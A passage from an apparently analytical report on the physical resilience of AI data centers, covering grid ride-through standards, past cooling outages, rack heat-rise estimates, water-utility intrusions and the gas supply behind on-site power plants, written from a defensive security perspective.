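NERC was worried about sudden load losses before the July event. On May 4, 2026, it issued a Level 3 alert, its strongest kind, after a survey found that grid companies generally lacked adequate ways to deal with the risks from computing loads. NERC addressed the alert's seven "Essential Actions" to the companies that plan and run the grid, not to the data centers.

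NERC also wants grid companies to work out which faults could cause an unacceptable loss of computing load. It advises them to test new sites before full operation, if possible by raising and lowering the voltage by 10 percent while the computers are running. They should also install recorders that capture how a site responds to a fault, and set up ways to reach its operators in an emergency. The companies had to report their progress by August 3, which was 12 days after the July event, but NERC cannot fine them for ignoring the advice.

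On July 16, FERC ordered NERC to submit a first set of binding standards for computing loads by the end of the year. *Reliability Compliance Update* (Mali, 2026) describes three drafts. The first covers the studies and technical data a site needs before it connects, and the second covers communicating and following operating instructions. The third covers coordination between a site's protective equipment and the grid's, to address the mismatch NERC found in 2024.

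The drafts passed their final industry ballot in October and would apply to sites of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kilovolts or more (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). Every campus named earlier is far above 50 MW. NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). NERC's first standards do not specify how severe a disturbance a data center must ride through, but PJM expects NERC to add that in 2027.

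PJM filed a proposal on November 16 that would set ride-through requirements from January 16, 2027, for computing loads of 50 MW or more. New sites would have to meet them before connecting, and existing sites would have a year to comply. PJM believes the rules would have reduced the effects of the July event if data centers had been following them.

*PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements*, a September draft by Egan and Choi (2026), sets out how a site would have to stay connected through a voltage dip. The site could draw less power from the grid during the dip and use its batteries to help. Once the voltage was back within 10 percent of normal, the site would have two seconds to return to more than 90 percent of its earlier demand, so it could not stay on diesel for half an hour after a fault that lasted a twentieth of a second. Cooling equipment could disconnect if voltage fell below 35 percent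 of normal, because chillers and pumps tolerate deep dips poorly.

Egan and Choi also describe Dominion's own requirement that large electronic loads be able to ride through at least six automatic reclosing attempts of 50 to 70 milliseconds each, which is close to what happened in 2024. The slides don't give the requirement's date or the sites it covers, so the July event does not prove that data centers violated it.

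Texas has gone further, with a rule that took effect on August 1, 2026. The rule exempts many sites that were operating or had signed a connection agreement before mid-November 2025, so many of the state's first AI campuses may never have to comply.

Under these rules, data center owners accept some risk for the grid's benefit. Sites now switch to batteries readily because doing so costs almost nothing and a failed rack is expensive. If they stay connected during a fault, the disturbance travels further into the building before the backup takes over. Savalia supports the change but warns that some equipment needs new software from its manufacturer, some designs would take years to alter, and some installed equipment cannot stay connected through a fault at all. PJM's one-year deadline for existing sites may be difficult to meet.

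## Cooling failures at data centers

Batteries seem to have kept the servers in northern Virginia running through the voltage dips. Cooling equipment often has less protection. A chiller's large motors trip easily when the voltage sags, and the chiller can take several minutes to restart, so a dip lasting a fraction of a second can leave a hall without cooling long after normal power returns.

Several cloud companies have lost cooling at data centers since 2023, apparently by accident in each case. Their incident reports give some idea of how long computers keep running without cooling and how often the heat ruins them.

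### Two voltage dips

On August 30, 2023, lightning struck electrical infrastructure 18 miles from a group of Microsoft data centers in eastern Australia. The resulting power dip shut down chillers at several buildings, and 13 of the chillers failed to restart on their own, according to DatacenterDynamics. Staff had to go to the roof to deal with them by hand.

The worst problems were in two halls that shared seven chillers, five running and two on standby. Three staff were on site that night, according to iTnews' *Microsoft had three staff at Australian data centre campus*. The five running chillers failed to restart two minutes after the dip, according to the timeline in Brent Ozar's *Why Australian Azure SQL DBs Went Down for 8+ Hours* (2023). Monitoring systems detected failing storage after nearly two hours, and an hour later, with the chillers still down, Microsoft decided to shut off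 both halls.

All but two of the affected database servers were back about 12 hours after the dip. Customers had problems for about 46 hours, based on the times given in Information Age, and Microsoft finished the last repairs to its services on September 3. iTnews reports that heat "fried" components in some storage machines, while staff shut down others in time. With so many machines off, some customers could not reach any copy of their data.

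Google had a similar accident on July 15, 2026, at a rented data center in the Netherlands. Google Cloud (2026) traces it to a three-millisecond voltage drop. The drop took the chillers' controller offline, and without its signal the pumps that circulate chilled water did not restart. The chillers still had power but shut down because no water was flowing. A second cooling system should have taken over, but construction work had put it out of service.

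The first storage systems shut themselves down 68 minutes after the fault. After 125 minutes the hall reached 44°C, above the safe limit for its machines, and Google's engineers then turned off everything they could still reach. Cooling returned after 4 hours and 41 minutes, and the last service recovered the following morning. Google lists failed components in a backup power unit but no computers lost to the heat.

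In both accidents the electrical disturbance was trivial, and the damage came from equipment that did not restart afterward. This is a different weakness from poor ride-through, where equipment fails to keep running during a disturbance. A site can overheat even with ample power from the grid or its own generators.

### CME and Amazon

Cooling can also fail without any electrical fault. In November 2025 a data center in Aurora, Illinois, overheated, halting trading at CME Group, one of the world's largest derivatives exchanges. The data center's operator, CyrusOne, said its staff and contractors had not followed the procedure for draining the cooling towers before freezing weather, and that this overloaded the cooling system (Energy Connects, *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says*).

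This failure developed slowly. CyrusOne first warned clients at 4:19 a.m. Central time on November 27, according to a confidential report described in Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Woes Started 12 Hours Before Markets Opened* (2025). More than 16 hours later, CME sent out a notice, quoted by Doherty, Almeida and colleagues (2025), that its markets had halted. The markets stayed shut for over ten hours. CME had a backup site near New York but chose not to use it because its information suggested a short outage, a person familiar with the decision told Bloomberg, whose story Insurance Journal (2025) carried.

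Moving to another site is disruptive, so managers put it off while they expect a quick repair. An outage caused by sabotage may therefore last longer if nobody understands its cause than if it is obviously serious from the start.

On May 7, 2026, several chillers failed at once in one hall in Amazon's northern Virginia region. According to the company's status updates, reproduced in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), servers shut down automatically when they exceeded their temperature limits. Amazon took 21.5 hours to restore cooling to its earlier level. Six hours later, a small number of virtual machines and storage volumes were still out of service. Amazon did not explain in the updates why the chillers failed or whether the remaining problems involved damaged hardware.

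One of the customers was the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. It ran the system that matches buyers with sellers on five machines in one building to save fractions of a second, and the system needed at least three of them. Trading stopped when Amazon's fault took down three, according to Coinbase's *A postmortem of our May 7, 2026 outage* (2026). Coinbase needed about eight hours to reopen its markets. InfoQ's *Coinbase Postmortem Reveals How a Localized AWS Failure Triggered a Multi-Hour Trading* (2026) attributes much of the delay to this design and to a second fault in Amazon's messaging service. A training cluster has the same weakness on a much larger scale, since its GPUs also sit close together and wait for one another.

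| Incident | Cause | Time until shutdown | Time until recovery | Computer hardware lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Australia, August 2023 | Voltage dip; chillers failed to restart | Just under 3 hours to the decision to shut down two halls | About 12 hours for most databases; about 46 hours for customers | Some storage components; no public count |
| CyrusOne and CME, Illinois, November 2025 | Cooling towers drained incorrectly | Over 16 hours from the first warning to the trading halt | Over 10 hours for trading | No public figure |
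| Amazon, Virginia, May 2026 | Several chillers failed at once; no public explanation | No reliable public figure | 21.5 hours for cooling; over 27 hours for the last machines | No public figure |
| Google, Netherlands, July 2026 | Voltage dip; pumps failed to restart | 68 minutes for the first storage systems | 4 hours 41 minutes for cooling; about 15 hours for all services | None listed |

The table gives no time to shutdown for Amazon because Coinbase reports that the chillers failed in the same minute that Amazon reports the first servers failed. One company probably copied the other's time. Some of Coinbase's machines ran for another two hours.

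All four sites were back in use within days. However, these failures were accidents, and the operators could repair or restart their existing machinery. If an attacker destroyed the chillers, the operators would need new ones.

Cooling failures are also common enough that sabotage could be mistaken for an ordinary failure. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) attributes the year's major incidents mainly to software bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems rather than cyberattacks.

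### An AI cloud

None of those four halls was an AI training site. The closest public case concerns CoreWeave, which rents out GPU clusters. On November 20, 2026, it reported a cooling fault in part of one of its eastern US zones, along with disrupted storage, and said it had turned off some computing capacity to reduce the heat. The notice, reproduced in outages.live's *CoreWeave* (2026), dates from the first minutes of the incident, so it doesn't include the cause or any damage.

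The same zone had suffered a power incident from October 22 to November 3. CoreWeave may have kept that incident open after most customers had recovered, so twelve days is an upper limit on the interruption. Two faults in a month suggest that an AI site can lose capacity because of faults in its power and cooling equipment, without an attack.

### How fast a hall heats up

A simple heat balance explains why some halls have hours and others have minutes. If cooling stops completely, the temperature rises according to

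ΔT = P × t ÷ C

where ΔT is the rise in degrees, P is the heat load in kilowatts, t is the time in seconds and C is the heat capacity, meaning the number of kilojoules needed to warm the coolant by one degree. The metal around the coolant absorbs heat too, so a more realistic C includes it.

*Job Class Thermal Intent Aware Liquid Cooling Allocation for AI Data Centers* (2026) uses a fuller heat balance for a liquid-cooled rack. The rack's heat capacity includes the chips, cold plates, copper pipework and water in the loop. Some heat leaks through the chassis into the room, and the flowing coolant carries away the rest. Operators can adjust only the coolant flow. If it stops, far too little heat leaks out through the chassis to keep a modern AI rack cool.

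The following example compares such a rack with an older air-cooled one, using assumed round figures. A liter of coolant absorbs about 4 kilojoules per degree, a cubic meter of air about 1.2, and a kilogram of metal about 0.5.

| | Liquid-cooled AI rack | Air-cooled rack |
|---|---|---|
| Heat load | 200 kW | 10 kW |
| Coolant per rack | 100 liters of liquid | 50 cubic meters of air |
| Heat capacity of the coolant | 400 kJ per degree | 60 kJ per degree |
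| Time to warm by 20 degrees, coolant only | 40 seconds | 2 minutes |
| Metal per rack | 1,000 kg | 500 kg |
| Heat capacity with the metal | 900 kJ per degree | 310 kJ per degree |
| Time to warm by 20 degrees, with the metal | 90 seconds | About 10 minutes |

Liquid stores heat much better than air, and the AI rack has about three times the heat capacity of the older rack. But it produces 20 times as much heat, so if cooling fails, it overheats in about a seventh of the time.

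*Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026), an independent design study for computers in space, gives a similar result for a 5 kW module weighing 25 kg. The module has the same heat load per kilogram as the metal in the AI rack above. Without cooling, it would warm by about 0.4 degrees per second and use up a 25-degree margin in about a minute.

The example assumes that everything in the rack warms evenly, but if the pumps stop, the liquid inside each cold plate stops moving and the chip above it heats up much faster than the average. If only the chillers fail, the pumps keep the coolant circulating, and all the liquid in the building's pipes and tanks helps absorb the heat. A site can therefore last longer without its chillers than without its pumps.

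Google's hall in the Netherlands took far longer to overheat than the ten minutes in the air-cooled column. If it started at 24°C, which is a guess, it warmed by one degree about every six minutes. Part of the hall had lost power and was giving off no heat, and the walls and floor absorbed some of the heat from the rest. The hall may also have been lightly loaded. The simple balance is therefore better for comparing two designs than for predicting when a given building will fail. A temperature record from a liquid-cooled AI hall would be more useful here, but no operator appears to have published one.

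### Why the computers usually survive

A processor measures its own temperature and slows down as it nears its limit, which reduces the heat it gives off. If it still gets too hot, the hardware cuts the power, so the heat load falls almost to zero and the temperature stops rising. A cooling failure that could have caused lasting damage then causes an interruption instead.

Protection against overheating has to be automatic in a dense rack. According to the orbital study's calculations, hardware must cut the power within a few seconds at most, and moving the work to other machines is too slow to save the chips. The servers in Amazon's hall shut themselves off automatically. In the Netherlands, four of Google's storage machines failed from overheating and were working again a little over two hours later.

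The safeguard is also built into the servers rather than the chillers or their controllers. An intruder who controlled the whole cooling plant could stop the computing, but that control alone would not let them switch off the protection in each machine. To destroy GPUs with heat on a large scale, a saboteur would probably have to break into the cluster as well, so attacking the cooling supply would no longer be easier than attacking the cluster itself.

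The safeguard is imperfect, since heat still ruined some of Microsoft's components. That damage gives some support to the American Security Project's warning that a loss of cooling can destroy hardware, but the components were parts of storage machines, and Microsoft has not reported losing whole halls of processors. Google's shutdown was also partly manual, and its engineers did not finish it until an hour and 26 minutes after the hall had passed the safe temperature. Google plans to improve the automatic trigger for some of its services.

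Recovery takes longer than repairing the cooling because staff cannot turn everything on at once. Amazon brought racks back in phases as cooling capacity returned, since a full restart would have overheated the hall again. Google's last service came back more than ten hours after the hall had cooled.

Losing storage may delay an AI developer more than losing GPUs. If the only checkpoints are in the overheated building, the developer can't resume the training run elsewhere until someone restores the machines that hold them. A developer with a recent copy at another site can resume there if it has enough spare GPUs.

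### Dependence on water

If a water main failed at a one-gigawatt site with evaporative towers, road tankers could not replace the 7 million gallons the site needs each day, because a 9,000-gallon tanker would have to arrive about every two minutes.

Cooling fails less suddenly when a data center loses its water supply than when it loses its pumps. The cooling towers keep working until their basins and any storage tanks run low, which gives operators time to reduce the load or save checkpoints. A site with a day of stored water could keep running through a burst main or a short cyberattack, but few owners would want to build tanks that hold enough for a week.

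Closed loops like the one at Microsoft's Atlanta site remove most of this dependence, and warmer coolant can also reduce the need for chillers. Heat flows only from a warmer body to a colder one, so coolant that returns from the racks at 55°C can shed its heat into 35°C air using only fans and a large radiator, while coolant at 20°C would need refrigeration or evaporation.

When cooling fails, chips that run on warm coolant start closer to their temperature limits. *Job Class Thermal Intent Aware Liquid Cooling Allocation for AI Data Centers* assumes coolant enters the racks at 27°C, while NVIDIA's Rubin machines accept it at up to 45°C. In the rack example, starting 18 degrees warmer means the chips reach their limits about 80 seconds sooner. An operator gets some of that time back in cool weather, when the coolant arrives well below 45°C.

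Hot weather reduces spare cooling capacity in every design. A fault that a site could keep running through in winter, when it has idle chillers in reserve, might force a shutdown in summer. Hale (2026) reported in *The summer heat is hitting data centers hard* that rising temperatures, heat waves, drought and water stress threaten more than half of the world's data center capacity.

### Attacks on water utilities

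Hackers have repeatedly broken into American water utilities since 2023, but the best-known attacks did little to disrupt the water supply. In November 2023, a group that US agencies link to Iran's Revolutionary Guards took over a controller at a pumping station near Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. Staff switched the station to manual operation, and customers kept their water. In January 2024, hackers caused a water tank in Muleshoe, Texas, to overflow for at least half an hour before the town switched to manual control. Mandiant later linked the group that claimed responsibility to Sandworm, the Russian unit behind the Ukrainian blackouts.

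Two later cases had even less physical effect. Arkansas City, Kansas, ran its treatment plant by hand after an intrusion in September 2024. The following month American Water, which serves millions of people, shut down its billing system and customer website but found no sign that the attack had affected its plants.

These attacks show that outsiders can reach the equipment that moves water, and the Muleshoe hackers caused a physical effect. None of the four attacks cut off water to a town or a large industrial customer. The hackers may not have been trying very hard, since the first two groups seemed to want publicity. Volt Typhoon, which has also entered a water utility, has been more patient and sought less attention, so the record of conspicuous attacks may understate what a state could do.

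### Protecting the cooling plant

Researchers have shown that attackers can compromise some of the controllers that run heating, cooling and other equipment in buildings. Operators therefore try to keep these controllers on a separate network, with no direct path from the internet or the company's office computers. The separation has to cover outside contractors' connections too, because many contractors maintain chillers remotely.

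A control system on a separate network can still fail because of its own errors. In 2019 a software bug stopped the cooling in part of an Amazon data center in Tokyo, and staff had to set equipment by hand, according to The Stack. In October 2026 an underground cable failed outside one of Google's London data centers, and a logic error in a power controller contributed to an outage of about six hours, according to Haranas. An intruder could imitate such faults, so the same precautions are useful against accidents and attacks.

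Manual operation is the most important response to a cooling failure. In the Netherlands, staff ended a cooling failure by switching the pumps from automatic to manual control. This works only if the equipment has manual switches and enough people on site know how to use them. When cooling failed at night on Microsoft's Australian campus, three people were on site, the chillers were on the roof, and staff had less than three hours before they had to shut down two halls. Staff at a liquid-cooled AI hall might have only a minute or two, so manual control there would shorten an outage but could not prevent it.

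A site can store cold water to gain more time. If the site gives off 100 MW of heat and the stored water can warm by 10°C before it is too hot to use, ten minutes of cooling would take about 380,000 gallons, and an hour about 2.3 million. A 380,000-gallon tank could cover the restart of the chillers after a voltage dip, but it would not help much if someone had destroyed them.

The pumps need UPS power because stored water can't cool the servers unless it circulates. Pumps use much less electricity than the servers, so batteries for them are relatively cheap. The danger is greatest in a hall where the GPUs have batteries and the pumps do not, because the chips keep producing heat after the coolant stops. If neither has a UPS, the GPUs and pumps stop together, which ends the computing but leaves little heat to damage the chips.

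The controllers need backup power as well. Google's chillers in the Netherlands had electricity throughout, but the small computer that coordinated them shut off. The site's staff have since given the controllers a portable UPS.

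## On-site power plants and what they still depend on

A campus that makes its own electricity can keep running when the local utility fails. Many AI companies are now building power plants at or beside their data centers, so hacking a utility's network or setting fire to a distant power line may threaten future campuses less than today's. But these plants still need fuel, maintenance and working controls, and most burn natural gas delivered by pipeline.

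### How much on-site power there is

Industry writers call these plants behind-the-meter because they are on the customer's side of the meter that measures power from the grid. According to the newest count, by the market research firm Cleanview, gas projects at American data centers total 4.9 gigawatts (GW) in operation and 15.8 GW under construction (Newsroom America, *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants in US*, 2026). By October, developers had announced more than 115 GW in total, over twice California's peak demand.

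Plans for on-site power have grown quickly. In February, Cleanview's *Bypassing the Grid* counted 56 GW at 46 data centers. Thomas's June edition counted about 90 GW at 59 data centers, more than a quarter of all data center capacity planned in the United States. Only four projects, totaling about 2 GW, were running at the time, and xAI's two Colossus sites near Memphis accounted for three quarters of that.

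For its June count, Cleanview searched hundreds of permits, company filings and press releases, then checked satellite images for signs of construction. Air permits are especially useful because they often list the exact model and number of generators. But a permit can be cheap and easy to get. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), written for SemiAnalysis, describes a proposed 560 MW plant in Texas that received its air permit in less than four weeks for a $900 fee. The analysis therefore counts only binding equipment orders, which totaled 75 GW by September.

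Two other trackers define the plants differently. The research firm BloombergNEF uses permits, news reports and company announcements to count on-site gas plants worldwide, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026). Almost 90 percent of the projects it found are in the United States. Global Energy Monitor, a nonprofit that tracks energy projects, has the highest total because it includes any American gas plant built mainly to serve data centers, whether or not it is behind the meter. *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double* (Martos, 2026) explains this definition.

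| Tracker and date | What it counts | Planned or ordered | Under construction | Operating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BloombergNEF, March 2026 | On-site gas plants worldwide | 114 GW | 7.5 GW | 2 GW |
| Cleanview, June 2026 | On-site power at US data centers | About 90 GW | 1.1 GW | 2 GW |
| Global Energy Monitor, mid-2026 | US gas plants mainly for data centers | 189 GW | 16.9 GW | Not in this count |
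| SemiAnalysis, September 2026 | Binding orders for on-site equipment | 75 GW | No separate figure | About 3 GW of computing hardware by year-end |
| Cleanview, October and November 2026 | On-site gas plants at US data centers | Over 115 GW | 15.8 GW | 4.9 GW |

Cleanview's figure for capacity under construction rose too fast between June and November to reflect building work alone. In October, *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW* (Thomas, 2026) reported that this capacity had roughly quadrupled since June, which would make it about 4 GW. Cleanview launched a new tracker that month, so a change in method probably explains part of the increase.

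Epoch AI's tracker measures how much power a campus can use, not how much it generates. Combined with Cleanview's data, it shows that on-site plants are already common at the largest AI data centers. Two of the three largest on Epoch AI's November list, Colossus 2 and Stargate Abilene, have gas turbines on site.

### How much of it developers will build

Cleanview's founder, Michael Thomas, estimates that only about 30 percent of proposed American gas-fired projects have historically started operating, according to Human Progress' *US data centers are driving a surge in gas fired power projects*. At that rate, developers would build about 35 GW of the 115 GW they have announced. The plants already running or under construction total about 21 GW.

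AI companies have more money than most power developers, and the 75 GW of binding orders suggests that 35 GW could be too low. But many projects are still little more than announcements. More than half of the data center projects in Global Energy Monitor's count have no named manufacturer for their turbines or engines, and nearly a quarter have no start date. Fermi America's website describes its huge Project Matador in Texas as under construction, but when Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* appeared in June, satellite images had shown no noticeable building work for months. The company could not raise the money because it had no tenant.

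Thomas (2026), in *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers*, expects the November elections to lead to pauses on planned data centers in some of the largest markets and to fewer on-site gas plants in some states.

In June, Thomas forecast that between 5 and 13 GW would be running by the end of 2027, depending on delays. The low figure now looks too cautious, since 4.9 GW was already running a year before that date. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that on-site plants will power well over half of new American data centers from 2028, though the grid still serves most existing ones.

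### What kinds of plants they are

Gas turbines are the most common choice. Many are adapted from aircraft engines and are small enough to arrive on a trailer. Reciprocating engines, which work like a car's engine, are smaller still, usually 0.5 to 20 MW each. Fuel cells turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction instead of burning it, so they cause less air pollution and often need a simpler permit.

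The June report lists permitted equipment from five manufacturers, which together supply 94 percent of the capacity Cleanview could identify. Sorted by technology, it comes to roughly the following:

| Technology | Capacity | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gas turbines | 12.4 GW | 49% |
| Reciprocating engines | 9.0 GW | 36% |
| Fuel cells | 3.9 GW | 15% |

These shares may not hold for the much larger capacity without a named manufacturer. Engines make up only about a quarter of Global Energy Monitor's total, but their share is growing fast because engine capacity for data centers more than tripled in the first half of 2026. S&P Global estimates that more than 80 percent of announced on-site generation in North America would use natural gas. The fuel cells that data centers are buying generally run on gas too.

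Batteries are not in the table because they store electricity rather than generate it, but they are a large part of these plants. The chief financial officer of Liberty Energy, which builds power plants for data centers, told investors that its clients' battery capacity averages half their gas capacity. The batteries mainly absorb the power swings of AI training, which are too rapid for generators to follow.

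None of the four plants running in June was nuclear. Fermi has announced four reactors totaling 4.5 GW, but they are years away from a permit, and its first 2 GW would come entirely from gas. Meta has a deal with the reactor company Oklo for a 1.2 GW nuclear campus that might open around 2030.

### Speed and the wait for turbines

Companies build these plants mainly because they can't get a grid connection soon enough. Rabobank puts the wait for a connection at three to seven years, while a data center takes one to two years to build. An analyst at BloombergNEF also named speed as the biggest motive. Neither lists security as a reason, so any protection against sabotage is mostly a side effect.

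The delay is expensive. Thomas estimates that an AI data center earns $10 to $12 billion a year for each gigawatt of power. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that a power plant for an off-grid campus costs about $5 billion per gigawatt of computing hardware. About six months of revenue could therefore cover the plant, so a developer might accept an inefficient or unfamiliar design to get it a year sooner.

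Large turbines now have long waiting times of their own. In July 2026, GE Vernova had a backlog of 116 GW and was taking reservations for delivery in 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). Siemens Energy's customers were waiting three years or more (Penrod, 2026, *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*). Orders were still arriving at a record pace in November, and the company sees no sign of a quick fall in demand (Penrod, 2026, *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035*). Rabobank puts the wait at three to seven years for the heaviest turbines but only 90 days for fuel cells.

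These waits have pushed developers toward smaller machines. Only one of the projects in Thomas's June report planned to use heavy-duty turbines. Crusoe, which develops the Abilene campus, ordered 29 turbines from Boom Supersonic, an aircraft company that had never sold a power plant.

After an attack, a campus that lost a heavy-duty turbine might have to wait as long for a replacement as it would for a large transformer, which now takes more than two years to get. A rich company could buy another customer's place in the queue, and Holbrook and colleagues found one such sale at 16 percent above the original price. Engines and small turbines would be easier to replace because factories make more of them, and a campus with hundreds can usually run without a few.

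### Three ways to combine a plant with the grid

The protection an on-site plant offers depends on how the campus connects it to the grid. In the traditional arrangement, the campus runs on grid power and its generators start only if the grid fails. Microsoft's Atlanta site also runs on grid power but has no backup generation for its GPUs. Epoch AI's *Methodology* notes that backup capacity at the largest AI data centers is increasingly well below their peak demand.

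In the second arrangement, a campus has both its own plant and a grid connection, as at Stargate Abilene, which Crusoe develops for OpenAI. In January 2026, Crusoe completed ten turbines there with a combined capacity of 360 MW, and it has ordered 19 more of the same family for Abilene or its other sites. The turbines let OpenAI begin large training runs before the full grid connection was ready, and they can serve as backup once it is.

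How well a grid connection backs up an on-site plant depends on how much power it can deliver to the campus. Holbrook and colleagues give the example of a 1,000 MW data center with 1,200 MW of its own generation. If its grid connection can also carry 1,000 MW, the campus can lose its whole plant and keep running. If the connection can carry only 250 MW, losing the plant would force the campus to shed three quarters of its load. Some connections only let a plant sell power to the grid, so they provide no replacement supply.

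A grid connection also gives the authorities some control over a data center's power supply. A 2025 Texas law lets ERCOT, which runs most of the state's grid, disconnect large users during an emergency. By May 2026, Texas regulators had approved two arrangements in which a data center draws on a power plant that used to serve the public. Both require the plant to return its full output to the grid within 30 minutes if ERCOT asks, and the data center to cut its consumption or switch to backup power. During a regional shortage, such a data center could therefore lose power from the plant next door even if the plant is working normally.

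The third arrangement is full separation from the grid. In October 2025, Oracle announced a deal with the power company VoltaGrid for 2.3 GW of gas generation at its Texas AI data centers, including an off-grid campus for OpenAI in Shackelford County. Holbrook and colleagues report that this campus will use more than 500 engines to supply 1.4 GW of computing hardware. In Utah, Joule Capital Partners has announced an order for 4 GW of engines for a campus with no utility connection.

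An on-site plant's separation from the public grid may be temporary. Meta's 366 MW plant in El Paso, made up of 813 small generators, will serve only the company's data center for its first five years and may then join the grid. Epoch AI expects that even a data center that starts on its own power "will almost always be connected to the grid at some point".

Under ordinary conditions, an off-grid campus may be less reliable than one on the grid. Holbrook and colleagues have seen off-grid projects plan for power 99 or 99.9 percent of the time, which allows 88 or 9 hours of outage a year. The American grid averages about 99.93 percent, or roughly six hours of outage. Adding a grid connection to an off-grid plant can cut expected outages by about 90 percent. A full-sized plant with a full-sized grid connection is therefore probably safest for the campus, but it costs more, and developers built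 their own plants because the grid connection was late.

### Dependence on gas

An intruder who can only open a utility's breakers cannot cut power to an off-grid campus. Such a campus also avoids the kind of line fault that made data centers in Virginia switch to backup power, but it needs an uninterrupted supply of gas.

Holbrook and colleagues describe a Texas contract for 150 million cubic feet of natural gas a day, enough to run about 750 MW of engines. At that rate, a 1 GW plant would need about 200 million cubic feet a day. Natural gas takes up about 1/600 of the space as a liquid, so a day's supply would fill about 2.5 million gallons of tanks. Without a pipeline, around 250 road tankers would have to arrive every day. Some power companies truck in gas to start a campus before its pipeline is ready, but this works better for the first few buildings than for a finished gigawatt site.

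A nearby pipeline doesn't guarantee a supply of gas. The pipeline company must deliver up to an agreed amount each day to customers with firm contracts, but it can cut off those with interruptible contracts when supplies are tight. Even a firm contract is little help if pipeline equipment fails. Holbrook and colleagues think one pipeline is usually not enough and list remedies such as a second independent feed, stored liquefied gas, or generators that can also burn another fuel.

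Gas and electricity supplies failed together in Texas during the winter storm of February 2021. The cold froze equipment at gas wells, processing plants and power stations across the state, and more than 4.5 million people lost power. FERC and NERC investigated and found that freezing and fuel problems caused about three quarters of the unplanned generator outages. More than half of the affected generating units burned gas.

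The two systems also made each other's problems worse. ERCOT ordered utilities to cut off customers to save the grid from collapse, and some of those cuts stopped electric equipment at gas facilities, which left power stations with even less fuel. An off-grid campus that bought gas from those suppliers would have had the same problem, because its fuel would still have depended on the public grid.

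The storm is strong evidence that many gas plants can fail for the same reason, but much weaker evidence that an attacker could make them fail. An attacker can't cause a statewide freeze, and Texas has since required power plants and important gas facilities to prepare for cold weather. The risk is still relevant to AI because so much of the new capacity is in Texas, which has 77 of the 189 GW in Global Energy Monitor's count.

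A deliberate attack would more likely affect one pipeline or one company's control system. Dragos reported that the Chinese group Voltzite has already entered American pipeline operations. If a campus gets its electricity from gas, this kind of access could be as useful to a saboteur as access to a utility.

### Many small generators and one common cause

Thomas points out that a single 400 MW turbine has no redundancy, while twenty 20 MW machines give engineers many ways to design around a failure. A simple calculation shows how much difference this makes. Suppose a campus needs 400 MW and each generator is out of service 5 percent of the time, which is an assumed figure. If the generators fail independently, the probability that exactly k out of n are unavailable is

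P(k) = C(n, k) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k generators from n. The last column of the table adds a common cause, such as a loss of gas or a fault in shared controls, that stops every generator 1 percent of the time.

| Design | Total capacity | Chance of having less than 400 MW | Chance of having less than 200 MW | Chance of having less than 200 MW with a common cause |
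|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 400 MW turbine | 400 MW | 5% | 5% | 6% |
| Two 400 MW turbines (N+1) | 800 MW | 0.25% | 0.25% | 1.2% |
| 21 units of 20 MW (N+1) | 420 MW | 28% | Less than one in a billion | 1% |
| 24 units of 20 MW (N+4) | 480 MW | 0.6% | Less than one in a billion | 1% |

One spare isn't enough for 20 small generators, because at least two of the 21 will be out of service 28 percent of the time. But each generator short of 20 reduces the campus's power by only 5 percent, so the operator can switch off a few racks and keep the rest running. Four spares make shortages rare and require only 20 percent more capacity than the campus needs, while the design with two large turbines requires twice what it needs.

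The common cause removes most of this advantage. The chance of losing more than half the power rises from less than one in a billion to one in a hundred, or about 88 hours a year. Adding more spares would not reduce it. Only a separate source of power would help, such as the grid or generators that use a different fuel.

These probabilities cover ordinary faults, not sabotage. But a campus powered by small generators is also much harder to shut down by damaging individual machines, so an attacker has a reason to look for something the generators all share.

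### Controls, maintenance and the loss of the grid's support

The generators at a campus usually have similar controls, since companies buy them in bulk. Five manufacturers supply nearly all the equipment Cleanview could identify, so a software fault in one product could affect several campuses at once. However, Holbrook and colleagues count 22 manufacturers with large off-grid orders from data centers, up from 12 a year earlier.

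An off-grid plant also needs remote monitoring, technicians nearby and a supply of spare parts. Outside companies often provide these services, and some, such as VoltaGrid, sell electricity under long contracts instead of just selling the generators. A specialist company may run a plant better than an AI company could, but if its staff can change settings remotely, an intruder in its network might be able to as well, perhaps at several customers' plants. The 2025 shutdown of a Polish steam turbine is evidence that hackers can stop this kind of machine.

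The machines need regular maintenance because they run almost all the time. Caterpillar's example schedule has a partial overhaul after 20,000 hours and a major one after 80,000, which is two and a half years and ten years at 8,000 hours a year. A campus with 500 engines on that schedule would have to overhaul about four a week, so a long interruption in the supply of parts would gradually reduce its power. Most of these plants are too new to have reached the first overhaul.

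AI training can wear out on-site turbines faster. At Colossus 1, the load jumped by 10 to 20 MW several times a second, which can twist a turbine's shaft back and forth and shorten its life. xAI installed 150 MW of batteries in response. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* reports growing concern about the reliability of off-grid sites.

On the public grid, thousands of heavy spinning generators resist sudden changes in frequency. They also supply a surge of current during a short circuit, and many breakers rely on that surge to detect the fault and cut off the damaged section. An off-grid campus has to provide both functions itself. Engines and turbines can supply five to ten times their normal current during a fault, but batteries and fuel cells can supply only about 1.2 to 2 times. Without extra equipment, a site that relies on batteries and fuel cells may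 therefore fail to isolate a short circuit, and a small fault could spread.

On-site solar panels and batteries can power a data center without a gas supply. Crusoe and the battery company Redwood Materials run a small data center in Nevada on 12 MW of solar panels and used car batteries, with the grid as backup. It had power 99.2 percent of the time over seven months. A gigawatt campus would need much more land and storage.

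### Power and computing in one place

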